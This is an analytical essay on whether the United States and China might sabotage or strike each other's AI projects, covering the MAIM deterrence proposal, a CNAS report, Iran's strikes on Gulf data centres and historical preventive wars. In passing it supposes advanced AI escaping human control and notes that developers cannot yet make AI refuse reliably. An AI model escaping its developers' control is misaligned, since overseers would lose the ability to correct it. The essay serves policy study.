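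The main argument that states could detect a rival's AI project is that AI companies are easy to spy on. Hendrycks and colleagues think one undisclosed flaw in a common phone or office program would be enough to watch most of them. Delaney agrees that American companies probably can't keep Chinese intelligence out, but points out that following a project is much easier than predicting its effects. A spy could read every message in a laboratory without learning whether its next model would threaten China, because the researchers might not know either.

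Red lines are hard to draw because AI advances in small steps. A leading country could add chips and enlarge its training runs (the long computations that produce AI models) a little at a time, without giving its rival a clear reason to attack on any particular day. Delaney replies that a vague threat can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly which jets or drones a NATO country would shoot down, but it would probably send more if it knew that NATO countries wouldn't shoot any down. Delaney adds that a state could show where its limits are by starting with minor sabotage, which would leave time to negotiate before it did anything worse.

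The second reply is hard to reconcile with another part of the plan, because a government will struggle to hide its sabotage and also use it to send a message. Hendrycks and colleagues count the unpredictability of training runs as an advantage because it helps to hide sabotage. But training runs also fail by accident, as some of OpenAI's did in 2026. If China sabotages a run and the Americans put the failure down to bad luck, they learn nothing about China's limits.

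### Could sabotage stop a project?

Mazarr and his colleagues also argued that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Work might continue underground or across many sites. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that burying a very large data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one. The project could cost several hundred billion dollars, and a rival could sabotage it during construction or threaten something else of value. Delaney adds that computing power is still concentrated in relatively few places.

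They are probably right that this makes AI projects vulnerable for now, but how vulnerable depends on what the attacker wants. Delaney counts China's attacks as successful if they delay American AI development by six months. The best Chinese models have recently been about that far behind the best American ones. A six-month delay might therefore let China catch up, but ending American work on superintelligence would take much more.

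MAIM relies heavily on cyberattacks because they could do serious damage without starting a war. But cyberattacks have rarely had broad and lasting strategic effects, according to Sulmeyer's *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (2026). Attackers have struggled to predict the effects of their operations, work within secrecy rules and assemble enough experts. AI that can break into well-protected networks should ease the shortage of experts, but it may help less with predicting effects. A government that believed its survival was at stake would want to be sure its sabotage had worked, and it might move on to air strikes if it wasn't sure.

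Mazarr and his colleagues point out that a state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked it could then prevent an attack. The threat of sabotage would therefore give each side a reason to hurry and to hide its progress. Rivals would then have to act earlier, when the evidence was weakest, and governments acting on such evidence sometimes attack programmes that don't exist.

### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

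Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of mutual assured destruction. Second-strike capability made nuclear deterrence stable because each superpower could safely wait, whereas MAIM depends on attacking a project before it is finished. Mazarr and his colleagues feared that this would create "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and colleagues say that MAIM would add to nuclear deterrence without replacing it, and that both depend on shared vulnerability. Delaney observes that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in the 1930s, so an idea's strangeness is a poor reason to reject it. These are fair points, but they don't answer Mazarr's objection. A government with second-strike capability can ignore a doubtful warning because it will still be able to retaliate later. A government that relies on sabotage may be too late if it waits, so each apparent advance by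 its rival seems to leave it less time to act.

Nuclear weapons might still limit such a contest. Delaney expects China to fear American retaliation, especially for strikes on American soil. Data centres support the economy and the armed forces as well as AI research, so Washington might see an attack on them as broader than China intended.

Delaney estimates how likely MAIM is to work if the United States is ahead. He sees a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If so, he thinks China is 60 per cent likely to delay American AI development by at least six months through sabotage or strikes, and the United States is then 60 per cent likely to back down. Multiplying these figures gives MAIM about a 25 per cent chance of working.

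The same figures imply a 17 per cent chance that China attacks and the United States does *not* back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). That might not lead to war, since the United States could rebuild and carry on. These are one researcher's guesses, and Delaney acknowledges that China would be less willing to attack if it expected a strong American response. But even a much lower probability would be a serious drawback for a strategy meant to keep the peace.

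According to Delaney, whether MAIM is *desirable* depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely people are to build superintelligence safely without a long delay, and how much worse a future dominated by one country would be than a shared one. Someone who thinks AI will almost certainly escape human control unless development pauses may accept a considerable risk of strikes.

### What the CNAS report asks for

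The most widely reported American proposal on this subject is much more limited than MAIM. In *Superpowers and AGI*, which CNAS published on 27 August 2026, Jacob Stokes imagines a world in which AGI is imminent or already exists. One of his nine recommendations is that officials rehearse "when and how the United States might intervene" if China seemed likely to build it.

Stokes wants the government to consider diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks and military strikes on the data centres that train and run China's AGI, including strikes before China has finished developing it. At an online event on 3 September, he said the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. His report does not recommend carrying out a strike.

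Stokes also calls strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war, according to *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires* on the French technology site Developpez.com. Bombing would cross a threshold that the United States and China have never crossed. Wilkins quotes him as saying that cyber sabotage, by contrast, "might not provoke large-scale retaliation".

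Other parts of the report weaken the case for a strike. Stokes writes that building AGI would not automatically make either country dominant. The country that built it would first have to turn it into wealth and military power, which might take a long time or fail. That delay would give the United States time to copy the technology. Stokes recommends preparing to do this, and he also recommends diplomatic channels to China about AI. He wants officials to track the resources that go into AGI and the performance of the most advanced systems, which would also make a false alarm less likely.

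The American reaction was partly ridicule. Wilkins summed up the idea as a plan to "simply bomb their data centers to smithereens". William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group in Washington, warned that strikes could start a war between two nuclear powers. He called it extremely reckless to attack data centres over how China might use them in future.

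Guancha took the phrase in its headline from Hartung's remark. The article was more careful than the headline suggests. It said that a think-tank report was not a government decision, but that discussing strikes openly still poisoned the atmosphere. Kankan News was harsher and said the report had exposed America's "black hand".

Asking officials to think through an attack before a crisis is reasonable. In 1964 Robert Johnson's study of an attack on China's nuclear sites helped show why it was a bad idea. But Johnson wrote secretly for the government, whereas Stokes published his recommendation, and Chinese readers learned of it within days. This publicity would be useful under MAIM, since a threat can't deter a government that has never heard of it, but it also makes China harder to reassure.

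### Iran's strikes on data centres in the Gulf

In March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran attacked Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The strikes support part of the argument for MAIM, because they showed that a government at war may treat commercial data centres as targets and that these large buildings are hard to protect.

But the strikes are weak evidence about whether China or the United States would attack the other's AI project in peacetime. Iran was already at war, so it did not have to decide whether hitting a data centre was worth starting a war. The data centres were in two small countries without nuclear weapons, far from American territory. Iran was also retaliating in a conflict that was not about AI, whereas a preventive attack on an AI project would aim to stop a rival from becoming stronger years later.

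The Gulf strikes are a better guide to what might happen in a war over Taiwan. Delaney thinks attacks on AI infrastructure in the United States would seem less outlandish if the country were already fighting China. China might then attack data centres both to weaken the American war effort and to slow American AI research.

### Protection, retaliation and reassurance

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller considers three ways to discourage a preventive attack. A state can protect its AI project so that an attack would probably fail, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rival that the project is not a threat.

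In the earlier example of a leader convinced of AGI's power, the highest risk of nuclear war the leader would accept would fall from 30 to 9 per cent if protection cut a strike's chance of success from 40 to 10 per cent. Reassurance could have a similar effect. If it lowered the leader's estimate of the chance that the rival would use AGI against the country from 80 to 40 per cent, the highest acceptable risk would fall to 12 per cent.

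The threat of retaliation doesn't change these limits, but it makes an attack seem riskier to the attacker. It could deter an open missile strike, but it is less convincing against sabotage that the victim can't trace or that is too minor to go to war over.

A rival that cannot trust the leader's promises will fear the leader's future strength. Protection and retaliation make acting on that fear less attractive, but they don't solve this commitment problem. Reassurance addresses the fear directly, but it has to come from a government that may later have good reasons to break its word.

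### Surviving a rival's breakthrough

A country can also prepare to withstand its rival's AI instead of trying to stop it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry and infrastructure more resilient and develop ways to counter new weapons that a rival's AI might produce. The proposal draws on the Cold War, when second-strike capability stabilized the nuclear rivalry. The strategy is not designed to win the race to AGI or to slow it down.

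Being able to counter the new weapons matters most for the commitment problem. A weaker state needs a promise from a stronger one only because the stronger one could do it great harm. If the weaker state can limit that harm, a broken promise does it less damage. In Powell's model, a state that expects its rival's chance of winning to rise by 25 percentage points should fight if war would destroy less than 20 per cent of what is at stake. If better defences cut the expected rise to 10 points, the threshold falls to about 9 per cent.

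But the same defences can frighten the other side. An American system that could defeat China's AI-enabled weapons might also protect the United States from retaliation after an American attack. The superpowers worried about missile defence for the same reason.

Mazarr proposes a strategy he calls "Resilient Equilibrium", which combines resilience with mutual restraint. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects and would work together on shared dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would also improve its intelligence on Chinese AI, keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind, and make its infrastructure and society better able to cope with AI-enabled attacks.

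Mazarr's argument depends on how he expects superintelligence to arrive. He thinks it will come through many small advances, unevenly across fields, and take years to produce much of its practical advantage. No country would then have a moment of total superiority for its rivals to fear. He is more worried about separate harms, such as an engineered disease or an attack on a power grid, and bombing a rival's data centres would do little to prevent those.

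Mazarr accepts that the United States and China don't trust each other enough for promises alone to work. A government that believed its survival was at stake could break a promise not to attack, and a leading state could break a promise not to dominate. His strategy therefore has to keep the gap between the countries small, which is most likely to succeed if he is right that progress will be gradual. Continued American investment might also look to China like an attempt to pull ahead.

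The evidence from 2026 on whether AI progress is gradual is mixed. AI advanced faster than usual, and the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in cryptography stayed secret for an unknown period. But no public discovery so far has given either country anything close to total superiority. A mistake about timing would do less damage to Frelinger and Mueller's strategy, because they want the United States to prepare for disaster whatever course AI takes.

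### Can a leading state bind itself?

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider the hardest version of the commitment problem. They ask how the United States could show in advance that, if it gained a decisive strategic advantage through AI, it would not use that advantage to threaten other countries' survival.

They identify two obstacles. First, a penalty that looks large today might seem trivial to a country that AI had made vastly richer and stronger. Second, even if today's leaders are sincere, voters could replace them, or the leaders could change their minds once domination became possible.

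Spending money to prove good intentions doesn't solve either problem. Suppose, for example, that avoiding a preventive attack is worth 10 to any American government, and that dominating its rivals is worth another 50 to an aggressive one. A restrained government would pay up to 10 to reassure China, but an aggressive one would pay up to 60, so China couldn't tell from the payment which kind of government it faced. A penalty for breaking the promise could reassure China, but only if it exceeded 50 and the United States couldn't escape it.

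Patell and Guest doubt that damage to America's reputation would be enough. Voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries might have little power left to do so. They suggest combining several modest measures:

- regular diplomacy about how the United States intends to use AI
- rules telling American AI models to respect other countries' sovereignty
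- a requirement to consult Congress before a first strike
- closer congressional oversight of secret weapons that AI helped to develop

Some of these could backfire. New oversight rules for AI weapons, for example, might suggest that such weapons were about to appear.

A more radical idea is for the United States to keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely. That country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. This would be a concrete loss, but an extremely powerful United States might take the chips back by force or no longer need them. Another radical idea is to build weapons that can fire only in response to an attack.

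In principle, the United States could also build AI that was unable or unwilling to help it dominate other countries, but developers cannot yet make AI refuse requests reliably. China would have to believe that every American system, known or secret, had this limit. Even a system with the limit might help invent dangerous weapons or design a successor without it.

Patell and Guest concede that none of this would fully reassure a rival that was certain both that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and that it wanted to use it. But few governments would be so certain. In the example of the convinced leader, reducing the fear is enough, and the reassurance may only need to last until the rival catches up. The commitment problem would be smaller but still unsolved, and it may be that no promise could solve it.

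Restraint doesn't address the other fear behind MAIM, that the United States might lose control of its AI. The United States can't guarantee a promise not to dominate China if it can't control the AI itself. China would also need evidence that the project was safe, which only technical progress and some form of inspection could provide.

### When protecting a project alarms a rival

Many measures that protect an AI project also make the project harder for a rival to stop or observe. The table below assumes that the United States is ahead.

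| American measure | Effect on the project's security | Likely effect on China's fear |
|---|---|---|
| Fortify or disperse data centres | Makes an attack less effective | Increases it, especially during construction |
| Build data centres far from cities | Little change, but an attack would kill fewer people | Little change |
| Allow inspections | May reveal targets | Reduces it if the project is harmless |
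| Keep chips in another country | Makes them easier to seize or destroy | Reduces it |
| Strengthen power grids, banks and hospitals | Little direct change | Little change |

Fortifying data centres is especially risky because it takes years and a rival can see it happening. Suppose a strike has a 40 per cent chance of stopping the project today but will have only a 10 per cent chance once the work is finished. The finished defences would discourage an attack, but the rival would have a reason to strike during construction, while its chance of success is higher. The danger would be greatest if a country fortified its data centres just as its AI was about to overtake everyone else's. Building them to be resilient from the start, while neither side expects a breakthrough soon, would be less alarming.

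Secrecy and inspections conflict in a similar way. Mazarr wants the United States to hide and disperse parts of its AI infrastructure, which would make inspections harder. But inspections can help an attacker choose targets, as Iran argued when it refused to let inspectors return.

Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM might oppose the strongest cybersecurity for AI companies, so that rivals can see what the companies are doing and won't need to bomb them. He suggests that those who would rather see the United States race ahead might want the strongest security, along with fortified data centres and a promise of severe retaliation. Weak security would be a risky way to reassure China, because criminals and other governments could use the same gaps to steal dangerous models.

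The United States could avoid some of these conflicts by protecting its society instead of its AI project. Stronger power grids and hospitals would limit the damage from a Chinese breakthrough without making an American project harder to stop. The United States could also avoid threatening China's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. If Fearon is right that AGI is unlikely to overcome a well-protected nuclear deterrent, China could then rely on its own forces for its survival instead of trusting an American promise. Patell and Guest note that the United States sometimes made a similar choice during the Cold War, when it designed its nuclear forces for stability even though this somewhat reduced its chances of winning a nuclear war.

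## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares nine decisions by governments about whether to attack a rising rival, all made long before anyone feared a rival's AI. In two of them, the United States chose to wait.

| Case | Perceived edge | Expected length | Feared future | Main error about the rival | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1914 | About a match for its enemies, for now | Opinion divided; the plan gave France 40 days | Russia too strong by 1917 | France would fall before Russia could mobilise | Four years of war and defeat |
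| Germany, 1941 | A better army than the purged Soviet one | 11 to 14 weeks | A stronger Soviet Union, perhaps allied with Britain | Far too low a count of Soviet reserves | Almost four years of war and defeat |
| Japan, 1941 | A fleet 70% the size of the American one | A long war after quick conquests | No oil, and a fleet only 30% as large by 1944 | Americans would tire of fighting | Almost four years of war and defeat |
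| United States and Soviet Union, 1945–54 | An atomic monopoly, then a larger arsenal | A long war | A Soviet surprise attack | First Soviet bomb expected about four years too late | No attack |
| United States and China, 1963–64 | Overwhelming nuclear superiority | A limited strike | A bolder China and more nuclear states | Wrong site identified as the source of bomb material | No attack; China stayed fairly cautious |
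| Israel and Iraq, 1981 | Aircraft that could reach the reactor | One raid | An Iraqi bomb | Iraq had no weapons programme yet | Reactor destroyed; secret programme begun |
| United States and Iraq, 2003 | Precision weapons and fast forces | Days to months | An Iraqi bomb | The weapons programmes had ended | Baghdad fell in three weeks; troops stayed until 2011 |
| Russia and Ukraine, 2022 | A larger, modernised army | Ten days | A well-armed Ukraine tied to the West | Few Ukrainians would resist | Still fighting |
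| United States, Israel and Iran, 2026 | Control of the air | Four to six weeks | An Iranian bomb and longer-range missiles | Iran could not keep up the fight for long | Still exchanging fire |

Five of these attackers planned to win within months, and all five were wrong. Some of their first operations went very well, but the attackers mostly misjudged how the other side would respond, such as by raising new armies, fighting as insurgents or closing a strait. Expecting a long war made American planners cautious about the Soviet Union, but Japan also expected one and still attacked.

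### The AI race, column by column

A government considering an attack over AI would have less evidence for judging its own advantage than the governments in any of these cases had, because nobody knows how to estimate the chance of winning a war from a stock of chips or a few months' lead in AI models.

No government has published a forecast of how long a war over AI would last. An attacker would probably plan for a war lasting days, because sabotage and strikes on data centres look more like Israel's raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor, which took a few hours, than the invasion of the Soviet Union. But Iraq was busy fighting Iran and could do little to retaliate, whereas China and the United States could each do enormous damage to the other.

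Governments might fear that a rival with superintelligence would dominate them permanently. That future is worse than most of those in the table, and much vaguer. German and Japanese planners could put dates on the dangers they feared, but nobody knows when superintelligence will come or whether it would allow permanent domination.

Governments could also race against a rival project that is making little progress. The Office of Net Assessment describes the American atomic bomb project as a race against "supposed parallel efforts in Nazi Germany". Germany never came close to a bomb, but fear of one sped up the American project and led the Allies to attack a plant in occupied Norway that made heavy water for German research. The Allies were already at war with Germany, so the mistake did little additional harm, but if the United States or China made a similar mistake about the other, it could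 start a war.

### Which cases get remembered

Nine well-known cases are a poor sample, because historians write most about wars that went badly, and decisions not to attack leave less evidence. Britain let the United States overtake it without fighting, and the Soviet Union did not start a war to prevent its steep decline in the 1980s or its later breakup. A list of attackers will also include too many governments that overrated their chances, even if governments generally judge their chances well, because those that underrate their chances usually don't attack.

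Expecting a short war looks more reasonable in a larger sample. *Logics of War* (Weisiger 2013) examined 103 wars between states since the end of the Napoleonic Wars. Half ended within 120 days and about 72 per cent within a year, so a leader who knew nothing else about a coming war would be right to expect a short one.

About a tenth of the wars were both long and intense, and these caused 86 per cent of the battle deaths. Only 14 of the 103 wars had a major power on each side, as a war between the United States and China would, and those 14 tended to be deadlier than the rest.

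### Two quick victories

In May 1967 Egypt moved its army into the Sinai desert, sent away the UN peacekeepers there and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. On the morning of 5 June, Israeli aircraft destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground. By 10 June Israel had beaten Egypt, Jordan and Syria and taken territory from all three.

The surprise attack explains much of the speed of Israel's victory. Egyptian troops then had to fight in open desert without air cover, and on the second day their commander ordered a hasty retreat that turned into a rout. Many other Egyptian soldiers were away fighting in Yemen. Israel also stopped after taking nearby territory and never tried to occupy Cairo or Damascus. Its confidence was justified, and American intelligence had also expected it to win quickly whoever struck first. It is less certain that Egypt was about to attack. Menachem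 Begin, who was in the Israeli cabinet in 1967, said in 1982 that the Egyptian troop concentrations did not prove that an attack was coming.

The 1991 war against Iraq began with bad guesses by Saddam Hussein, who had invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and conquered it within a day. According to Weisiger, he expected that the United States would not fight, that Saudi Arabia would not let it use bases, and that Americans would give up if they suffered heavy losses. He told the American ambassador that her society could not accept 10,000 dead in one battle. Public debate in Washington encouraged him. Cyrus Vance, a former secretary of state, predicted a bloody war that the United States would not win quickly.

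American officials had also worried about casualties, until they learned that the desert west of Kuwait was firm enough for tanks, so the coalition could go round the Iraqi defences instead of through them. By January President George H. W. Bush was working from estimates of fewer than 2,000 casualties. After more than five weeks of bombing, the ground war took four days.

Weisiger argues that the war was short because the fighting quickly corrected Saddam's expectations. Just before the ground attack, Iraq accepted a Soviet plan to withdraw unconditionally within three weeks, which would have been enough to prevent the war in January. But Bush now insisted on one week, so that Iraq would have to abandon most of its heavy weapons. That demand fits Fearon's reading of the war, in which Washington feared what a strong Iraq would do later. Saddam's optimism explains why he stayed in Kuwait,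 but by the time he agreed to leave, this fear had led Washington to demand more than a withdrawal.

Neither Israel's victory in 1967 nor the American-led coalition's in 1991 settled the underlying dispute. Egypt rebuilt its army with Soviet weapons and attacked in October 1973. Israeli leaders had discounted the warnings because the 1967 victory had made them so confident. Egypt made peace in 1979 in return for the Sinai, but the conflict over the West Bank continues. In 1991 Bush stopped short of Baghdad because he feared that the coalition would break up and that American troops would face guerrilla war in the cities. Saddam stayed in power under inspections and no-fly zones, and the United States went to war with him again in 2003. A quick campaign can push an army out of a territory, but the loser may recover, and it can then break the promises it made in defeat.

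### Counting preemptive and preventive wars

Preemptive wars are very rare. In a 1995 article, the political scientist Dan Reiter examined 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 and found three with a mainly preemptive motive: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 and Israel's attack in 1967. Even these had other causes, and historians still argue about the First World War.

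Lindley's *Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* (2006) gives a much higher figure because it counts preemptive and preventive wars together. It puts them at between 19 and 33 per cent of 79 major wars since the Napoleonic Wars, with a best estimate of 29 per cent. The share rose from 15–18 per cent before 1900 to 30–39 per cent after 1945. If both counts are roughly right, most of the wars in Lindley's figure were preventive. The ranges are wide because the results depend heavily on the rules for classifying a war, and the rise after 1945 is based on few cases.

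Such counts cannot show whether power shifts make war more likely, because they leave out the rising states that nobody attacked. Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, addressed this by comparing pairs of states. Nobody can observe what past leaders expected, so Bell and Johnson built a statistical model to forecast each state's future power and used its forecasts instead. When a state's expected chance of winning a later war rose, the other state in the pair became more likely to start a war against it, as the theory predicts.

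The effect may be small in ordinary years. *Commitment Problems*, a chapter of online teaching notes, runs a simpler test on neighbouring states and pairs that include a major power, from 1816 to 2010. A military dispute was more likely to start in a given year when the shift in power over the following year was larger. The increase was statistically significant but almost negligible in practice. Most of the disputes in such data never become wars, and most of the power shifts were slight, with a median of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The test also uses the shift that actually happened, which the dispute itself may have caused. The result is therefore weak evidence about a sudden, large shift of the kind people fear from AI.

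Large shifts in the balance of power also seem to produce longer wars. Weisiger measured the shift between the two sides over the ten years before each war, using an index of armed forces, military spending, population, industry and energy use. A change from equality to a two-to-one advantage would be a shift of 0.5. The table gives the model's predictions when other factors, such as terrain, are typical.

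| Shift in power before the war | Median length | Wars lasting over a year | Wars with over 100,000 battle deaths | Chance of ending in conquest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (10th percentile) | Under 2 months | About 6% | Well under 1% | Just over 5% |
| Large (90th percentile) | About 6 months | Over a third | About 10% | Over 50% |

Weisiger argues that a state fighting from fear of decline will not settle until it has removed the cause of the fear, which usually takes a very large victory. Such a state is also drawn to risky plans. The predicted chance that one side would try to win by a bold manoeuvre behind the enemy's lines rose from about 5 to 35 per cent. Leaders with a preventive motive therefore tend to bet on a short war in circumstances that make a long one more likely.

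The measure is only a stand-in for fear. It misses Britain's worries before the Crimean War and gives high scores to some wars in which nobody seems to have feared decline. The result is also not statistically significant by the usual test without the adjustments for other factors, though it holds under many other changes to the method. Even in the second row, most wars end within a year.

Attacks on nuclear programmes most closely resemble the limited strikes people now discuss for AI. Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen times since 1941 that states have targeted nuclear sites or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) also included cases up to 2000 in which a state seriously considered an attack but held back. They found that attacks were more likely between states with a history of violent conflict, and other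 researchers have reproduced this result from the same data.

Fear of what the other country would do with a nuclear weapon mattered more to attackers than the risks of attacking. Fuhrmann and Kreps found no sign that the prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation deterred them. That is worrying for AI, because countries could fear a rival's AI even more than a nuclear weapon. But the countries whose programmes they studied could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, so the finding may not apply to an attack on China or the United States, which could.

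### Why leaders overrate their chances

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in *The Causes of War* (1973) that wars usually begin when two countries disagree about their relative strength and end when the fighting has made them agree. Leaders who expect to win see little reason to give way. Blainey thought their confidence came from several sources besides the size of their armies, including hopes about what other countries would do, unrest in the enemy's country, nationalism and fading memories of the last war. Saddam in 1990 fits this account closely, but Japan in 1941 does not, because its leaders had a fair idea of American strength and went to war anyway.

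In 2006 Dominic Johnson and colleagues tested part of the idea in *Overconfidence in Wargames*. About 200 volunteers each led an imaginary country in a dispute with another over newly discovered diamonds, and they could arm, negotiate or attack. Before playing, they predicted how they would rank among all the players. On average they predicted a higher rank than they achieved, and the more overconfident players were more likely to attack. Men were more overconfident than women and attacked more often. Across the whole group, players with more testosterone expected to rank higher, but this pattern did not appear among men or women separately, so the experiment could not show that testosterone caused the higher expectations.

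These players were ordinary volunteers with no generals to consult and little to lose if they were wrong. The researchers also measured confidence without changing it, so aggressive people may just tend to be more confident. A better test of cause and effect would raise the confidence of randomly chosen players and see whether they attacked more than the others.

*Fortune Favours the Bold*, a 2011 study by Johnson and two others, reports that groups and governments seem to suffer from these biases even more than individuals do. In its computer simulation, overconfident states came to dominate the others, partly because they took more opportunities to conquer weaker neighbours, which may help explain why the biases persist. Such boldness would be far less useful against an enemy that could destroy the attacker's cities.

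Private information can produce the same pattern without bias. Suppose half of all states have good armies, half have poor ones, and each state knows only the quality of its own. A good army beats a poor one 80 per cent of the time, and equal armies have even chances. A state with a good army should expect to win 65 per cent of the time (the average of 80 and 50), and a state with a poor army 35 per cent. Across all states these expectations average 50 per cent, so nobody is overconfident.

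But when two states with good armies meet, each expects to win 65 per cent of the time. If each side's losses from fighting would be worth less than 15 per cent of the prize, no division of the prize would satisfy both. Every other pair of states can agree on a division. So every war in this imaginary world begins with both sides expecting to win, and a historian who studied only the wars would conclude that leaders were foolish. Each side could try to convince the other that its army was good, but a state with a poor army would make the same claim.

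The wargame experiment helps separate bias from private information as explanations because it included the players who never fought. Unbiased predictions by the whole group should average out near the middle, and these did not. The best historical evidence of bias comes from leaders who dismissed information they already had. The Russian planners whose own research found strong civic trust in Kyiv are harder to excuse than Saddam, who heard American senators argue against the war. Private information is also a weak explanation for long wars, as Powell points out. After two years of fighting, both sides know a great deal about each other's strength, yet some wars continue for years more.

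### What is different about AI

Nuclear weapons are the biggest difference. None of the wars in the first table began with an attack on a country that could retaliate with them. The larger samples also offer little evidence about such attacks, since nuclear-armed states have hardly ever fought each other on the scale that Weisiger counts as a war. India and Pakistan did in 1999, over mountain posts in Kashmir, and kept the fighting limited. If Fearon is right that AGI is unlikely to undo nuclear deterrence, an invasion to stop an AI project is much less likely than the history of preventive war suggests, though deterrence gives less protection against sabotage.

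Private companies, not governments, are building the most advanced AI. The German General Staff knew its own army, but officials in Washington learn much of what American AI can do from the companies that make it, and may misjudge their own side's capabilities as well as China's. Rivals can, however, test any model that a company sells abroad. A government that wanted to reassure its rival by slowing down would first have to control competing firms.

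Rivals can also copy AI faster than they could copy battleships or atomic bombs. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did, while Chinese developers have recently followed the best American models within months. This makes waiting safer for the side that is behind, but only if the leader can't do anything irreversible in the meantime.

AI's value in a war between great powers is untested. In 1990 American planners could check whether the desert would support a tank, and their forecast improved. Nobody can run a comparable check on a weapon that a future AI might invent, so two governments could disagree sharply about it for years. In the mathematical model in *Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022), which includes government borrowing, the most dangerous power shifts are the less probable but more extreme ones, and many people would describe superintelligence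 as that kind of shift.

Fighting might quickly show that one side had overrated its AI weapons, as it showed Saddam that he had overrated his army. If Blainey's account were complete, the war would then end. But a government that had attacked because it feared its rival's future models would have learned nothing about those models, so it would still have the same reason to fight.
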